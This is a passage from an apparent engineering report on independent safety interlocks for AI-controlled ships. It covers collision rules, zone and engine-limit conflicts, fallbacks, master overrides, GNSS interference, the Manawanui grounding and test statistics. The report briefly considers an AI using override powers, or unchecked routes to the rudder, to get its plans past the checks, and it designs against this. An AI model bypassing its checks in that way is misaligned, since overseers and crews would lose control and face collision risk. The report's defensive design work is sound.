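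*Navigation-GPT* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to recommend manoeuvres that comply with COLREG. The paper concludes from experiments in various navigation scenarios that the system is reliable. But the system advises an officer, who can reject bad recommendations, so a check that acts on its own needs a much lower error rate.

*WaterVideoQA* (2026) introduces a set of questions about videos filmed from vessels and a system called NaviMind, which looks up the relevant rule before it answers. In one head-on example, a general vision-language model recommends slowing down and waiting for the other boat to pass, while NaviMind retrieves Rule 14 and recommends a turn to starboard. The example was picked to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often either system is right, but it does show that a plausible answer can miss the manoeuvre the rule requires. Rule 14 applies only between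 power-driven vessels, so it supports NaviMind's answer only if the other boat is under power.

Christensen and colleagues tested an emergency planner in which the model only picks from ready-made paths. This suggests a sensible division of work for COLREG checks too. The model could just report that a vessel appears to be fishing, and the interlock could use that report to add a duty to keep clear. The interlock should not remove a duty based on the model's report alone.

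### When two automatic ships use different thresholds

Weber and colleagues tested what happens when automatic ships apply the same rules with different settings. They mainly used a decision-support program that Wärtsilä, a marine technology company, was still developing. Wärtsilä did not intend it for automatic use, but it had a mode that carried out its own suggestions. The program acted when another ship was due to enter the "safety domain", an oval around its own ship, within a set time.

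Reducing only the time setting, from 18 minutes to 12, 6 and 3, changed both the kind and the size of manoeuvre the program suggested. In one crossing, a container ship had to give way to a tanker, and the tanker had to hold its course. Only the container ship turned when both ships' domains reached 1 mile ahead, but the tanker turned too when its own domain reached 2 miles ahead.

Another run resembled the example crossing. The container ship was due to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. The container ship's domain reached only 0.37 miles ahead, while the tanker's reached 1 mile. At first the container ship's program detected no danger, then its output wavered, and finally it turned the ship to starboard. This brought the container ship into the tanker's domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard. The container ship then turned to port and ended up chasing the tanker.

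The example ship could get into similar trouble. Suppose its threshold is 0.5 miles and the other ship's is 1 mile. With a predicted distance of 0.71 miles, the example ship's program detects no risk and holds its course and speed. Five minutes later, the other ship's program classifies the example ship as not giving way and turns 30° to starboard, the side that Rule 17 favours. This cuts the predicted distance to 0.17 miles. If the example ship also turns 30° to starboard at that moment, the distance rises to 1.04 miles. Both programs have followed their own versions of the rules, but the outcome depends on how quickly the example ship reacts to a danger that, by its own threshold, did not exist a minute earlier.

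With three ships, some combinations of settings produced orderly tracks and others erratic ones. Human navigators had handled the same scenarios in an earlier project, and their tracks were orderly despite their different habits. The simulations used calm water and almost perfect data, so real conditions could well make the automatic ships less predictable. Part of the problem was that the program did not retain its previous role after each manoeuvre. It treated its new route as the plan and assessed the traffic afresh. The six-state chart avoids this particular fault.

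No ships collided in the simulator of Krasowski and colleagues, where all the ships used the same rule conditions. This suggests that agreement between ships may matter more than the exact thresholds. Weber and colleagues call for common standards that reflect how professional mariners behave. *Safety of autonomous shipping* proposes that ships share their intended routes, which would help them avoid close encounters. In the example crossing, this would tell the other ship whether the example ship planned to turn. Neither common standards nor route sharing helps with a fishing boat that transmits nothing.

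### Can conservative thresholds replace good seamanship?

Many mariners would object that the important words in COLREG have no numerical meaning. Weber and colleagues argue that a safe distance depends on traffic, weather, visibility, the type of ship and the officer's knowledge of the area. They call good seamanship extremely challenging to program, and cite a survey that found no papers on collision-avoidance algorithms covering situations where Rule 2 might apply.

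In one of their simulations, a ship heading north-east, with shallow water to the east, met another ship head-on. In some runs the program turned the ship to port to avoid the shallows, which breached Rule 14. In others it turned the ship to starboard and reduced the ship's safety domain. When the researchers added a stationary fishing boat, the ship passed only 260 m from the shallow water. A good officer on the other ship would probably have noticed the problem, which a program can miss, and turned early to leave more room.

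An interlock can work without a seaman's judgement because it only has to reject clearly bad manoeuvres. Designers can set its thresholds so that every doubtful case counts as a risk. This works well for a give-way vessel in open water, where turning earlier and further than necessary usually causes only a short delay. An interlock that made the example ship turn 40° at once would satisfy almost any reading of "ample time".

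However, a larger safety distance makes a stand-on vessel act sooner, when Rule 17 requires it to hold its course. In the overtaking simulations by Weber and colleagues, the overtaken ship never held its course. Large distances also fail in narrow water, where an interlock that requires a mile from other ships and half a mile from shallows may reject every available course, including the one a competent officer would take.

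Fuzzy logic, which scores a distance as partly safe on a scale from 0 to 1, still needs a threshold because the interlock must pass or block each command. It is better to use different thresholds for different roles. As a give-way vessel, the example ship might have to act at least 12 minutes before the closest approach and pass a mile astern. As a stand-on vessel, it might have to hold its course until 6 minutes before the closest approach, and then turn only to starboard. These figures are illustrations, and each ship would need its own for each kind of water.

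Thresholds can't determine the correct manoeuvre when COLREG doesn't specify one. Krasowski and Althoff note that a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel while giving way to another, and that the rules don't specify which duty comes first. An interlock can detect this conflict, but nobody can prove that a manoeuvre complies until regulators define compliance in such cases.

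## What should happen when the zone, the traffic and the engine limits conflict?

The crossing encounter becomes much harder when a zone blocks the turn. The example ship is heading north at 14 knots and must give way to a ship 4 miles east and 3 miles north of it, heading west at the same speed. In open water it would turn 40° to starboard and pass a mile astern.

Suppose an exclusion zone now begins half a mile to starboard, and shallow water a quarter of a mile to port. Both extend 2.5 miles ahead, so the other ship will pass north of them. The ship can turn to starboard only as far as about 010° without entering the zone, and steering 010° would cut the passing distance from 0.71 miles to 0.27. If it waits 11 minutes until it is past the zone, it must turn 132° to pass a mile astern of the other ship, and that course leads back into the zone. The AI therefore proposes to hold its course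 and slow to 7 knots.

### When a corrected command is worse than the original

If speed changes took effect instantly, the closest approach on this course would depend only on the example ship's speed, v, in knots:

d = |42 − 4v| / √(196 + v²).

| Speed | Revolutions | Closest approach | Which ship passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 knots | 100 | 0.71 miles | Example ship |
| 12 knots | 86 | 0.33 miles | Example ship |
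| 10.5 knots | 75 | 0 miles | Collision |
| 7 knots | 50 | 0.89 miles | Other ship |
| 6.6 knots | 47 | 1.0 miles | Other ship |

At 7 knots, the other ship passes ahead at 0.89 miles. A traffic check that requires a full mile would lower the ordered speed to 6.6 knots. But if the engine controls reduce the load only gradually, so that hot parts cool evenly, and hold the shaft at 75 revolutions per minute for the next 20 minutes, the ship travels at 10.5 knots and the two ships collide after 17 minutes.

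Ignoring the AI's proposal would have been safer than carrying out part of it. The example ship passes ahead of the other ship at 14 knots and astern of it at 7 knots, and both speeds are fairly safe. At some speed in between, the ships would collide, and the engine limit produced a speed in that range. An engine check cannot detect this danger because it has no data on traffic.

As with the barred speed range, when one interlock alters a command, all the others must check it again, using the speed the ship will actually have. Even if the ship slows as quickly as in an emergency stop, it needs five minutes to get from 14 knots to 7, which reduces the passing distance from 0.89 miles to 0.62. If the engine limit holds the ship at 10.5 knots first, each minute at that speed reduces the passing distance by about another 0.05 miles.

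Repeating the checks reveals the conflict but does not resolve it. On this course, the traffic check allows only speeds up to 6.6 knots and the engine check allows only speeds of 10.5 knots or more, so no speed passes both.

### Which limit should give way?

A fixed ranking is the simplest answer. If traffic comes first, zones second and engine wear last, the interlock cancels the engine limit and slows the ship to 6.6 knots. That is clearly right in this case, because avoiding a collision matters more than some extra engine wear. A ranking is also easy to inspect, and officers can learn it.

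The ranking works less well if nobody can cancel the engine limit. The ship can then either keep going at 14 knots and cross 0.71 miles ahead of the other vessel, or turn to 040°, pass a mile astern and spend 11 minutes in the zone. With traffic ranked first, the ship enters the zone. That may be acceptable if the zone is a survey area, where a research vessel is towing cables and has asked others to keep away. If it is a minefield, the ship risks an explosion to gain 0.29 miles of clearance. Ranking zones first keeps the ship out of the minefield, but it also makes the ship cross ahead of the other vessel when the zone only protects towed cables.

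Penalties allow for degree. The interlock gives each limit a weight, w, measures how far a manoeuvre exceeds it, s, and chooses the manoeuvre with the smallest total:

total = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ.

These penalties apply only when no command satisfies every limit, unlike a planner's cost terms. The table uses invented weights of 100 points for each mile of shortfall from the required one-mile distance, 3 for each minute in the zone and 0.5 for each revolution below the engine limit.

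| Manoeuvre | Limit broken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 14 knots | Passes 0.29 miles too close | 29 |
| Slow to 10.5 knots | Passes a full mile too close | 100 |
| Turn to 040° at 14 knots | 11 minutes in the zone | 33 |
| Cancel the engine limit, slow to 6.6 knots | 28 revolutions below the limit | 14 |

This method also cancels the engine limit if it can. Otherwise it keeps the ship going, which scores 29 penalty points, rather than turning it into the zone, which scores 33. If the zone's weight were 2.5 instead of 3, the turn would score 27.5 and the ship would enter. A designer could choose that weight months earlier without realising that it decides whether a ship enters a minefield.

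A zone's weight or rank should therefore depend on how dangerous the zone is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a predicted crossing at 0.71 miles ends in a collision one time in 1,000, and 11 minutes in the minefield ends in an explosion one time in 100. Staying out is then ten times safer. In the survey area, the worst likely outcome is a damaged cable or a fouled propeller, so the turn is better, especially if the master can first warn the research vessel by radio.

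| Method, if nobody can cancel the engine limit | Survey area | Minefield |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic ranked above zones | Enters | Enters |
| Zones ranked above traffic | Stays out | Stays out |
| Penalties, with 3 points a minute for any zone | Stays out | Stays out |
| Zones treated by their danger | Enters | Stays out |

The same reasoning applies to traffic. Passing another ship at 0.71 miles and colliding with it both break a one-mile limit, but the collision should rank as worse. Entering the minefield might even be the smaller risk if the only alternative were a near-certain collision.

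The drawback is that somebody has to assess the danger, and a warning may give few details. An area "dangerous to navigation" could contain a mine or a drifting container. The interlock should treat an unknown danger as serious until a person lowers the rating. Within each level of danger, it can still use penalties to select the smallest violation. An error in the penalty weights then matters much less, because the interlock would never accept a serious danger such as a mine to reduce engine wear.

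### A ship has no universal safe stop

An automated car usually stops when it has a problem it can't solve. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving, which defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition". The paper notes that this condition is not a safe state if its risk is still higher than people accept. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is usually safe by that measure, but a stopped ship often isn't.

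If the example ship goes full astern at once, and the engine allows it, the other vessel passes about 1.8 miles ahead and the two don't collide. But the ship takes more than ten minutes to stop, and it can then hardly steer and lies between shallow water and a closed zone. A one-knot current towards the shallows would put it aground within 15 minutes. In a traffic lane, every following ship would also have to avoid it.

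The other fallbacks have conditions of their own.

| Fallback | What it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | An engine that can deliver the lower speed | Passes at 0.89 miles at 7 knots, collides at 10.5 |
| Hold position | Thrusters strong enough for the wind and current | Not available |
| Circle | Clear water about 974 m wide | Passes at 0.2 miles after one circle, 1.1 after two |
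| Anchor | Shallow enough water and a ship that has almost stopped | Possible only after a ten-minute stop |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody who is ready to take control | No clearance gained until the person acts |

For a ship without strong thrusters, circling is the closest alternative to holding position. One full circle takes about five and a half minutes and delays the example ship without changing its engine speed. But the delay brings the ship back on course just in time to pass within 0.2 miles of the other vessel. Like any other command, a fallback has to pass the traffic, zone and engine checks before the ship relies on it.

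Handing control to a person is an incomplete fallback, because the ship has to do something while that person works out what is happening. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which remote operators performed worse supervising three vessels than supervising one. Whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over.

A fallback may have to last for hours. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure communication returns. If the ship drifts during that time, a one-knot current will carry it 6 nautical miles in six hours.

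The order in which a ship tries its fallbacks should therefore depend on where it is. In the open sea, the ship might slow down and then drift. Near a coast, it might slow down, stop and anchor. In a traffic lane, it might continue at reduced speed until the lane ends. IMO allows for this in the code's form for the ship's official record by asking designers to state any differences between phases of the voyage. But a list written in advance can't cover everything a ship may meet, such as a burning vessel at the end of the lane.

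### Letting a model choose among checked manoeuvres

In a December 2025 study, Christensen and colleagues let a vision-language model choose the fallback after an alert, but only from short paths that another program had already checked. That program discards any path that comes within 40 pixels of anything other than water in the camera image. The model can also choose to hold position. It describes the hazard in a few words for the remote operator, who can take over at any time with a joystick.

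The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs to real photographs with an image-editing AI, which may have made these hazards easier to spot.

Most of the tested models recognised the fires and signs but had much more trouble with the flags and swimmers, which were small and easily mistaken for buoys. On a scale from 0 to 1 for understanding the scene, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. GPT-5 at a low setting scored the answers. It was not told which company's model had written each one, but it may still have given higher scores to answers similar to its own.

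Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those ratings.

| Method | Choice acceptable to raters | Choice among raters' favourites | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low setting, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal setting, majority of three answers | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
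| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model did better than the simple rules, but the margin is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the model's score of 68%, and 35% to 65% for always going to starboard. Even the best model picked a path that the raters did not accept in about a third of scenes.

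In the ten fire scenes, a simulation moved the vessel along the chosen path at 1 knot. After a minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 m further from the fire than at the start, while a vessel that kept its course was 4.3 m closer. Results varied widely between scenes, and the vessel gained 19.5 m in one but ended up slightly closer to the fire in another.

The team also ran the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver's flag as the hazard. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, the vessel followed the chosen path, and the operator then took control and docked. The runs showed that the parts work together, but did not test whether the vessel would detect the hazard by itself, because somebody triggered each alert by hand.

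These delays would be tolerable for the example ship in the crossing encounter, since it travels about 116 m in 16 seconds and has 17 minutes before the collision. The list of choices is a bigger problem. The harbour system checks only that a path stays on the water, but each path on a cargo ship's list would also have to pass the traffic, zone and engine checks. In the crossing encounter with a fixed engine limit, the list might be empty. The harbour vessel would then hold position, which the example ship can't do.

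The harbour system also makes only one decision per alert. That is reasonable for a vessel moving at 1 knot for a minute or two, but over 17 minutes the other ship may turn. The researchers recommend a fast model that repeats its assessment, and slower models when there is time. The basic arrangement also suits larger ships, because even a model that misinterprets the scene can only choose from a list of manoeuvres that have all passed the same checks.

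### Who has the last word?

Suppose the master of the example ship decides that the survey area is the lesser danger and orders the turn to 040°. The zone interlock blocks the turn. The master can overrule it only if the interlock's designers made the limit cancellable.

The legal case for letting the master cancel it is strong. Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, as quoted by shipinspection.eu, bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" from preventing or restricting decisions that, in the master's professional judgement, are "necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment". The UK Government's *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997) use similar words to protect decisions necessary for the ship's safe navigation. The international code on safety management also requires companies to state that the master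 has overriding authority, which according to shipinspection.eu applies in normal conditions as well as emergencies. The MASS Code keeps this principle for autonomous ships.

V/34-1 seems to apply to an interlock, even though an interlock is not a person, because a person chose to install a limit that the master can't cancel. If the limit stops a turn that the master considers necessary to save lives, the owner has restricted the master through the interlock.

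There are still good reasons to have some limits that nobody on the bridge can cancel. The start interlock protects an engineer working beside the engine, whom a master ashore cannot see. The overspeed trip acts faster than any person could decide. Remote control adds another reason, because anyone who breaks into the shore centre can use the same overrides as a master working from there. IMO calls for a separate means of cutting off a compromised centre, but until somebody uses it, a fixed limit may be the only protection.

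These reasons apply best to dangers that the interlock can measure better than the master can judge. An engine's control system has reliable data on shaft speed. A zone interlock has only the text of a warning, which may be wrong or out of date, and it cannot compare the risk of entering a survey area with the risk from an approaching ship unless somebody has programmed it to. Fixed limits therefore make sense for a few machinery protections but not for exclusion zones.

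A third option is to let the master cancel a limit but record each cancellation, as ships already do when they use their reserve of engine power. The record would include the time, the limit, who cancelled it and the sensor readings. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) contain a proposal, in square brackets, that ships automatically store the time of every fallback response by the navigation system. The adopted navigation chapter does not include this proposal, but the code's general rules call for enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions.

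A master who expects awkward questions after every recorded override may wait too long before overriding a limit. It would help to record the cases in which the master leaves a limit in place as well, so that investigators can see the risks of both choices. The system should also wait until the ship is out of danger before asking for reasons.

### Overriding the AI is not overriding the interlock

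A master may distrust the AI but still want the interlock's protection, or may want to cancel one limit while letting the AI keep steering. In the crossing encounter, the quickest solution is to cancel the engine limit and let the AI slow the ship to 6.6 knots. A single button that switched off both the AI and every interlock would also remove the traffic check just when the ship needs it.

| Who steers | Limits | When it is useful |
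|---|---|---|
| AI | All active | Normal operation |
| AI | Master has cancelled one | The AI's plan is good but one limit blocks it |
| Person | All active | The AI is behaving oddly |
| Person | Person has cancelled one | The person has to enter a zone to avoid a collision |

Only a person should be able to cancel a limit in this way, and each cancellation should apply to one limit for a stated time. Otherwise, a limit that somebody meant to cancel for ten minutes near a survey area might still be off when the ship reaches a minefield.

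The code calls for a person to be able to take control immediately, but someone who grabs the steering lever in an emergency has no time to find a separate button to cancel the zone limit. One solution is a lever with a stop that the person can push through. The interlock limits the turn up to the stop. Pushing past the stop cancels the zone limit at once, sounds an alarm and makes a record. This lets the person take control immediately and makes it hard to cancel the limit by accident.

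The software behind the lever matters too. Christensen and colleagues' vessel blends the two sets of commands during a takeover:

command = (1 − k) × machine + (0.5 + 0.5 × k) × person,

where k rises from 0 to 1 as the person takes over. The blend gives a smooth transition and lets the vessel return to automatic control if the signal fails halfway. But if the person and the machine push equally hard in opposite directions, the machine prevails until k reaches one third. At 1 knot in a harbour this hardly matters. On a ship about to hit something, a person's order should replace the machine's at once.

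When nobody answers, the interlock has to settle the conflict alone. It could cancel a limit that protects only against wear if every other manoeuvre is more dangerous, but only if the designers chose that limit in advance and the flag state accepted the choice. The AI should not have this power, because it could use it to get its own plans past the checks. In the crossing encounter, the interlock might alert the master at once, wait two minutes, and then cancel the gradual cooling of the engine. If the ship held 14 knots for those two minutes and then slowed at the rate of an emergency stop, it would pass about 0.4 miles from the other vessel. Waiting for the master therefore removes a good part of the clearance, and the designers have to decide how much the ship can safely lose.

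## How can the interlock fail, and how can it be tested?

All the checks described so far depend on the interlock having the ship's correct position and the correct exclusion zones, and on every AI command passing through it. Any of these conditions can fail even when no part has broken down. For example, if the interlock has the wrong position, the ship can pass every check while inside a firing range.

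### Wrong positions

Ships get their position mainly from GNSS, the satellite systems that include GPS. Interference can leave a receiver with no position or a false one, and ships in the Middle East often experienced it in 2025. UKMTO (2025) received numerous reports of interference between 3 and 7 October, significantly more than in the same period a week earlier.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, on its way to Jeddah. According to the law firm HFW, the ship's GPS reportedly showed it further south than it really was, and at one point 80 km inland. People ashore also gave conflicting positions. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* quotes a consultant who used the ship's own broadcasts to place it about 100 nautical miles south of Jeddah, while a casualty notice from WK Webster (2025) placed it about 20 miles north-west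 of the port.

The case for interference comes from analysts rather than an official investigation. In an analysis published by the shipping news site gCaptain, the tracking company Pole Star Global attributes the southern positions to likely interference. UKMTO had received corroborating reports from other ships in the Red Sea the day before. The ship's operator had not publicly confirmed the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

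The evidence that interference was the cause is weaker for the collision of two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Just after midnight, Front Eagle turned sharply to starboard and hit Adalynn, and both caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports active interference in the area at the time. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, reports in *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* that false positions had earlier put the ship in Iran. However, the Inside GNSS article also notes that two ships can collide without interference when each turns to avoid the other. The recorded tracks can't settle the question on their own, because the positions ships broadcast come from the same receivers that interference affects.

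For an interlock, the size of a position error matters more than its cause. The example ship's margin for a head-on approach is 1,003 m, of which only 50 m is for position error. If the reported position is 500 m farther from the zone than the true position, the ship can end up 450 m inside the zone while the interlock's display shows it 50 m outside.

Large, sudden position errors are easier to catch than gradual ones. The jumps that Windward recorded in early 2025 averaged 6,300 km, according to gCaptain, but a ship at 14 knots moves only 72 m in ten seconds, so an interlock can reject such a jump outright. An error that grows slowly looks like the ship's own movement, so only a comparison with another source will reveal it.

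That other source may depend on the same satellites. GPS World's *RIN report* summarises a study by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, which drew on a survey of more than 100 experts and 300 captains. The institute found unnecessary links between GNSS receivers and radar, radios, NAVTEX receivers, speed logs and clocks. A zone with set hours depends on the clock as much as on the position. If the clock runs an hour fast, a firing range that is closed until 15:00 reopens for the AI at 14:00, an hour before firing ends.

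### Old warnings, shared parts and open paths

An out-of-date list of warnings looks as complete as a fresh one. Besides the parsing errors described earlier, a stopped receiver can leave the list out of date. NAVTEX stations have a slot every four hours, so nine hours of silence from a station within range suggests a fault. The interlock should display the age of its newest message and alert the crew when that age is implausible.

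A false warning can make the interlock close safe water, which may push the ship towards shallows or traffic. The interlock can still close the area at once, as long as the detour passes every other check and someone looks for the same warning on a second channel.

Sharing parts with the AI can undo most of the interlock's benefit. Suppose the AI proposes to enter a closed zone once in 100 voyages, and the interlock misses one such proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the ship enters a zone by mistake once in 100,000 voyages. Now suppose that 5% of the AI's bad proposals come from a wrong position reading, and that the interlock uses the same receiver as the AI. The interlock misses all of those proposals, and the rate rises to about one in 2,000 voyages. Making the interlock's program ten times more reliable would hardly change that rate.

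Even a perfect interlock cannot stop a command that bypasses it. Wan and colleagues' proof holds only if the AI has no other path to the actuators, which on a ship depends on cables and settings. The autopilot may accept orders from the ship's network, a backup bridge station or a technician's laptop, and a later upgrade may add another route. A simple test is to disconnect the interlock in safe water and have the AI order a turn. If the rudder moves, the AI has a path that bypasses the interlock. The owner should repeat the test after every refit.

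### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

The best-documented failure of this kind happened on HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, and did not involve AI. The ship ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 with 75 people on board because its crew did not realise it was in autopilot. Everybody abandoned ship safely, and it sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs the last minutes before the grounding from the voyage data recorder. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push in any direction.

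| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:13:08 | The ship is back in autopilot, heading 340° towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn to starboard, and the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts to sound |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders both thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power is at 100%, and both thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship runs aground at about 10.7 knots |
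| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

At 18:15 the ship was about half a mile from the reef and making roughly 6 knots. At a steady speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes, but it took only three. The recordings suggest that the thrusters' power responded to the levers but their direction did not, which would mean that trying to stop the ship drove it onto the reef faster.

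The court found no evidence that the steering or power had failed. The crew had assumed a thruster failure, but even then the correct first action was to take the ship out of autopilot. Nobody did so until almost 13 minutes after the first failed turn, when the recorder picked up the words "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

An interlock could easily create the same confusion. An officer who orders 095° and sees the ship settle on 088° may wrongly conclude that the steering is faulty and start emergency procedures. The interlock therefore has to show that it is limiting the order on the controls and displays the officer is already using, for example with a light on the steering lever and the words "limited to 088° by zone 118/26". It should also never pass on only half of an order, as the autopilot seems to have done.

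Training was also part of the problem. The officer supervising on the bridge had not completed all the thruster courses, and the electronic chart had no navigation plan for the survey. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors. The head of the navy also blamed differences between the fleet's ships, which mean people must learn new procedures whenever they move to another one. Merchant officers also change ships often and would face the same difficulty if every manufacturer designed its own interlock modes.

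The chart alarm sounded for more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, yet the court noted no comment on it in the audio recording. We can't tell from this whether anyone had learned to ignore it, as the engineers on the Viking Sky had with their oil alarms. If an interlock gives five false alerts a day and two real ones a month, only about one alert in 75 is real, which could teach a crew to ignore them. Raising the interlock's threshold may make it safer overall, even if alerts for a few real conflicts then come later. IMO is working on a related problem in engine control rooms, where DNV's *IMO MSC 111* expects new standards for managing alerts by 2028.

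### What independence requires

An independent interlock needs a position that does not come from the AI's satellite receiver. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of GNSS* (2025), guidance from the tanker owners' association, cites many reports that transport relying solely on satellite navigation is highly vulnerable. Near the coast, the interlock can measure radar distances and bearings to charted objects. A 1° bearing error shifts the position by about 200 m at a range of 6 miles. According to MarineLink, three UN agencies have asked governments to maintain conventional navigation infrastructure for contingencies, and fixed radar marks would serve this purpose well.

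Out at sea, there may be nothing to measure the ship's position from. The interlock can then estimate it from the last good position, using the compass and speed log, but the error grows over time. With an unknown current of up to one knot and a 2% error in the log, the example ship's estimated position may be off by about 400 m after ten minutes and 1,200 m after thirty. The margin around each zone has to grow at the same rate.

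When two position sources disagree, the interlock usually cannot determine which is right, so it should keep the ship where both reported positions are outside the zone. A third source allows a majority vote, but only if the three are independent. If the radar and the speed log both take a correction from the satellite receiver, a false satellite signal carries the same error into all three, and the vote accepts the wrong position.

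The interlock also needs its own processor and power supply, so that an AI program that freezes or fills the memory cannot stop it. The interlock's own program should be small so that it can be tested thoroughly. If its final decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, and a test can run through all of them in moments. Nobody can test a neural network that reads camera images this way. The predictive filters described earlier are also harder to test because they need a large optimisation program. One solution is to have a small, separate program check the optimiser's suggested correction before it goes to the rudder.

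If the interlock itself fails, it could leave the AI without limits by letting every command through, or leave the ship without a navigator by blocking them all. The table gives one workable set of responses to interlock failures on the example ship.

| What the interlock loses | What happens |
|---|---|
| Power, or a working program | A switch disconnects the AI, the autopilot holds a course, the engine keeps its speed and an alarm sounds |
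| Satellite position | The interlock uses radar, compass and log, with a growing margin |
| New warnings | It keeps all existing zones and alerts the crew |
| Reliable time | It treats every zone with set hours as closed |
| The shaft speed signal | It refuses speed changes from the AI and leaves the engine to its own protections |

The switch in the first row can be designed to open when regular pulses from the interlock stop. If the interlock sends one pulse every second and the switch opens after three missed pulses, the ship travels about 22 m before the switch cuts off the AI's control. The switch must leave the engine running, unlike the automatic shutdown on the Dali.

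Holding a course only gives the master time to order a turn, which is 11 minutes if a wide exclusion zone lies 3 miles ahead. A better design would store a checked escape course in the autopilot about every minute, to follow if the interlock fails.

### Looking for failures before they happen

Hazard analysis comes before testing, since engineers can test only for failures they have thought of. Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find accidents that could result from poor control as well as from broken parts. They draw the chain of control from the master down to the rudder and examine four ways each control action could be unsafe. The results for the interlock's action "limit the course to 088°" might look like this.

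| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the ship needs it | The position is 500 m wrong, so 095° passes |
| It takes place when it does harm | It blocks a turn that would avoid a collision |
| It comes too early or too late | The order reaches the rudder after the last chance to turn away |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The limit stays on after the range reopens, and the crew gets used to overriding it |

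In the Manawanui accident, nothing was broken, but nobody took the ship out of autopilot. STPA covers this as a necessary action that was missing, whereas a list of component failures would have left it out.

DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) to assess autonomous ships. Analysts go through the ship's functions, identify how each could fail, and compare the severity of the worst outcome with the independent safeguards that would remain. This suits new software, because any estimate of its probability of failure would be largely a guess. It also exposes shared parts, because two safeguards that use the same receiver should count as one. RBAT can't find a hazard that none of the analysts think of, so the group should include people who have stood watch on a ship.

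IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, covers how reliable a safety function has to be and how to build it. The Japanese classification society ClassNK wants shipping to adopt functional safety faster. Its 2023 white paper explains the concept with a railway crossing, where a bridge over the tracks removes the danger, while a gate is an added function that reduces it. An interlock is like the gate, and a route that stays 20 miles from every firing range is closer to the bridge.

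Simulation can cover rare events that would be dangerous to stage at sea. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, argues that traditional testing alone cannot capture every scenario an autonomous system may meet, and recommends combining virtual and real tests. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which assesses such systems, but the point is hard to dispute. The main risk is that the simulator uses the same ship model as the interlock. If both use an advance of 675 m, the interlock will pass every run, including those that represent shallow water, where the real ship needs 878 m. Someone other than the interlock's developer should build the simulator's ship model, preferably from trial data.

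Fault injection means creating faults on purpose and watching the response. Engineers can do most of it on a test bench, with the real interlock connected to a simulated ship. For the example ship, a first set might include:

- freezing the position, which leaves a value that looks valid but no longer changes
- offsetting the satellite position by 500 m while the radar stays correct
- setting the clock one hour fast
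- cutting the interlock's power in the middle of a turn
- delaying its output by 60 seconds

Each fault needs a written pass criterion before the test, such as "alert within 10 seconds and no entry into the zone". Otherwise, testers may be tempted to accept whatever the interlock did as reasonable.

Sea trials can then expose errors in the simulator. Instead of using a real firing range, the crew can draw an imaginary zone in open water, tell the AI to steer into it, and measure how close the ship gets. If each run takes 20 minutes, 300 runs take 100 hours, just over four days of continuous work. But all the runs would be in much the same weather and with the same cargo, which limits what they can show about other conditions.

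### How much a clean record proves

Call each occasion on which the interlock has to act a demand. If it fails with probability p at each demand, the chance that it passes n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still credible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 300, p is 0.00994, so 300 demands without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the interlock fails on less than about 1% of demands. p is approximately 3 / n.

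The same formula gives upper limits on the collision rate for earlier experiments that recorded no collisions. Vaaler and colleagues' filter avoided every collision in 100 runs of each artificial scenario, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%. Krasowski and colleagues had no collisions in 4,049 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 0.07%. These limits hold only for encounters like those in the simulator.

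For failures over time, the chance of none in T hours at a constant rate λ is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = 3.0 / λ.

A test to show that the interlock fails less than once in 100,000 hours has to run for about 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years for one ship operating day and night. A single failure during that time would raise the required time to about 474,000 hours.

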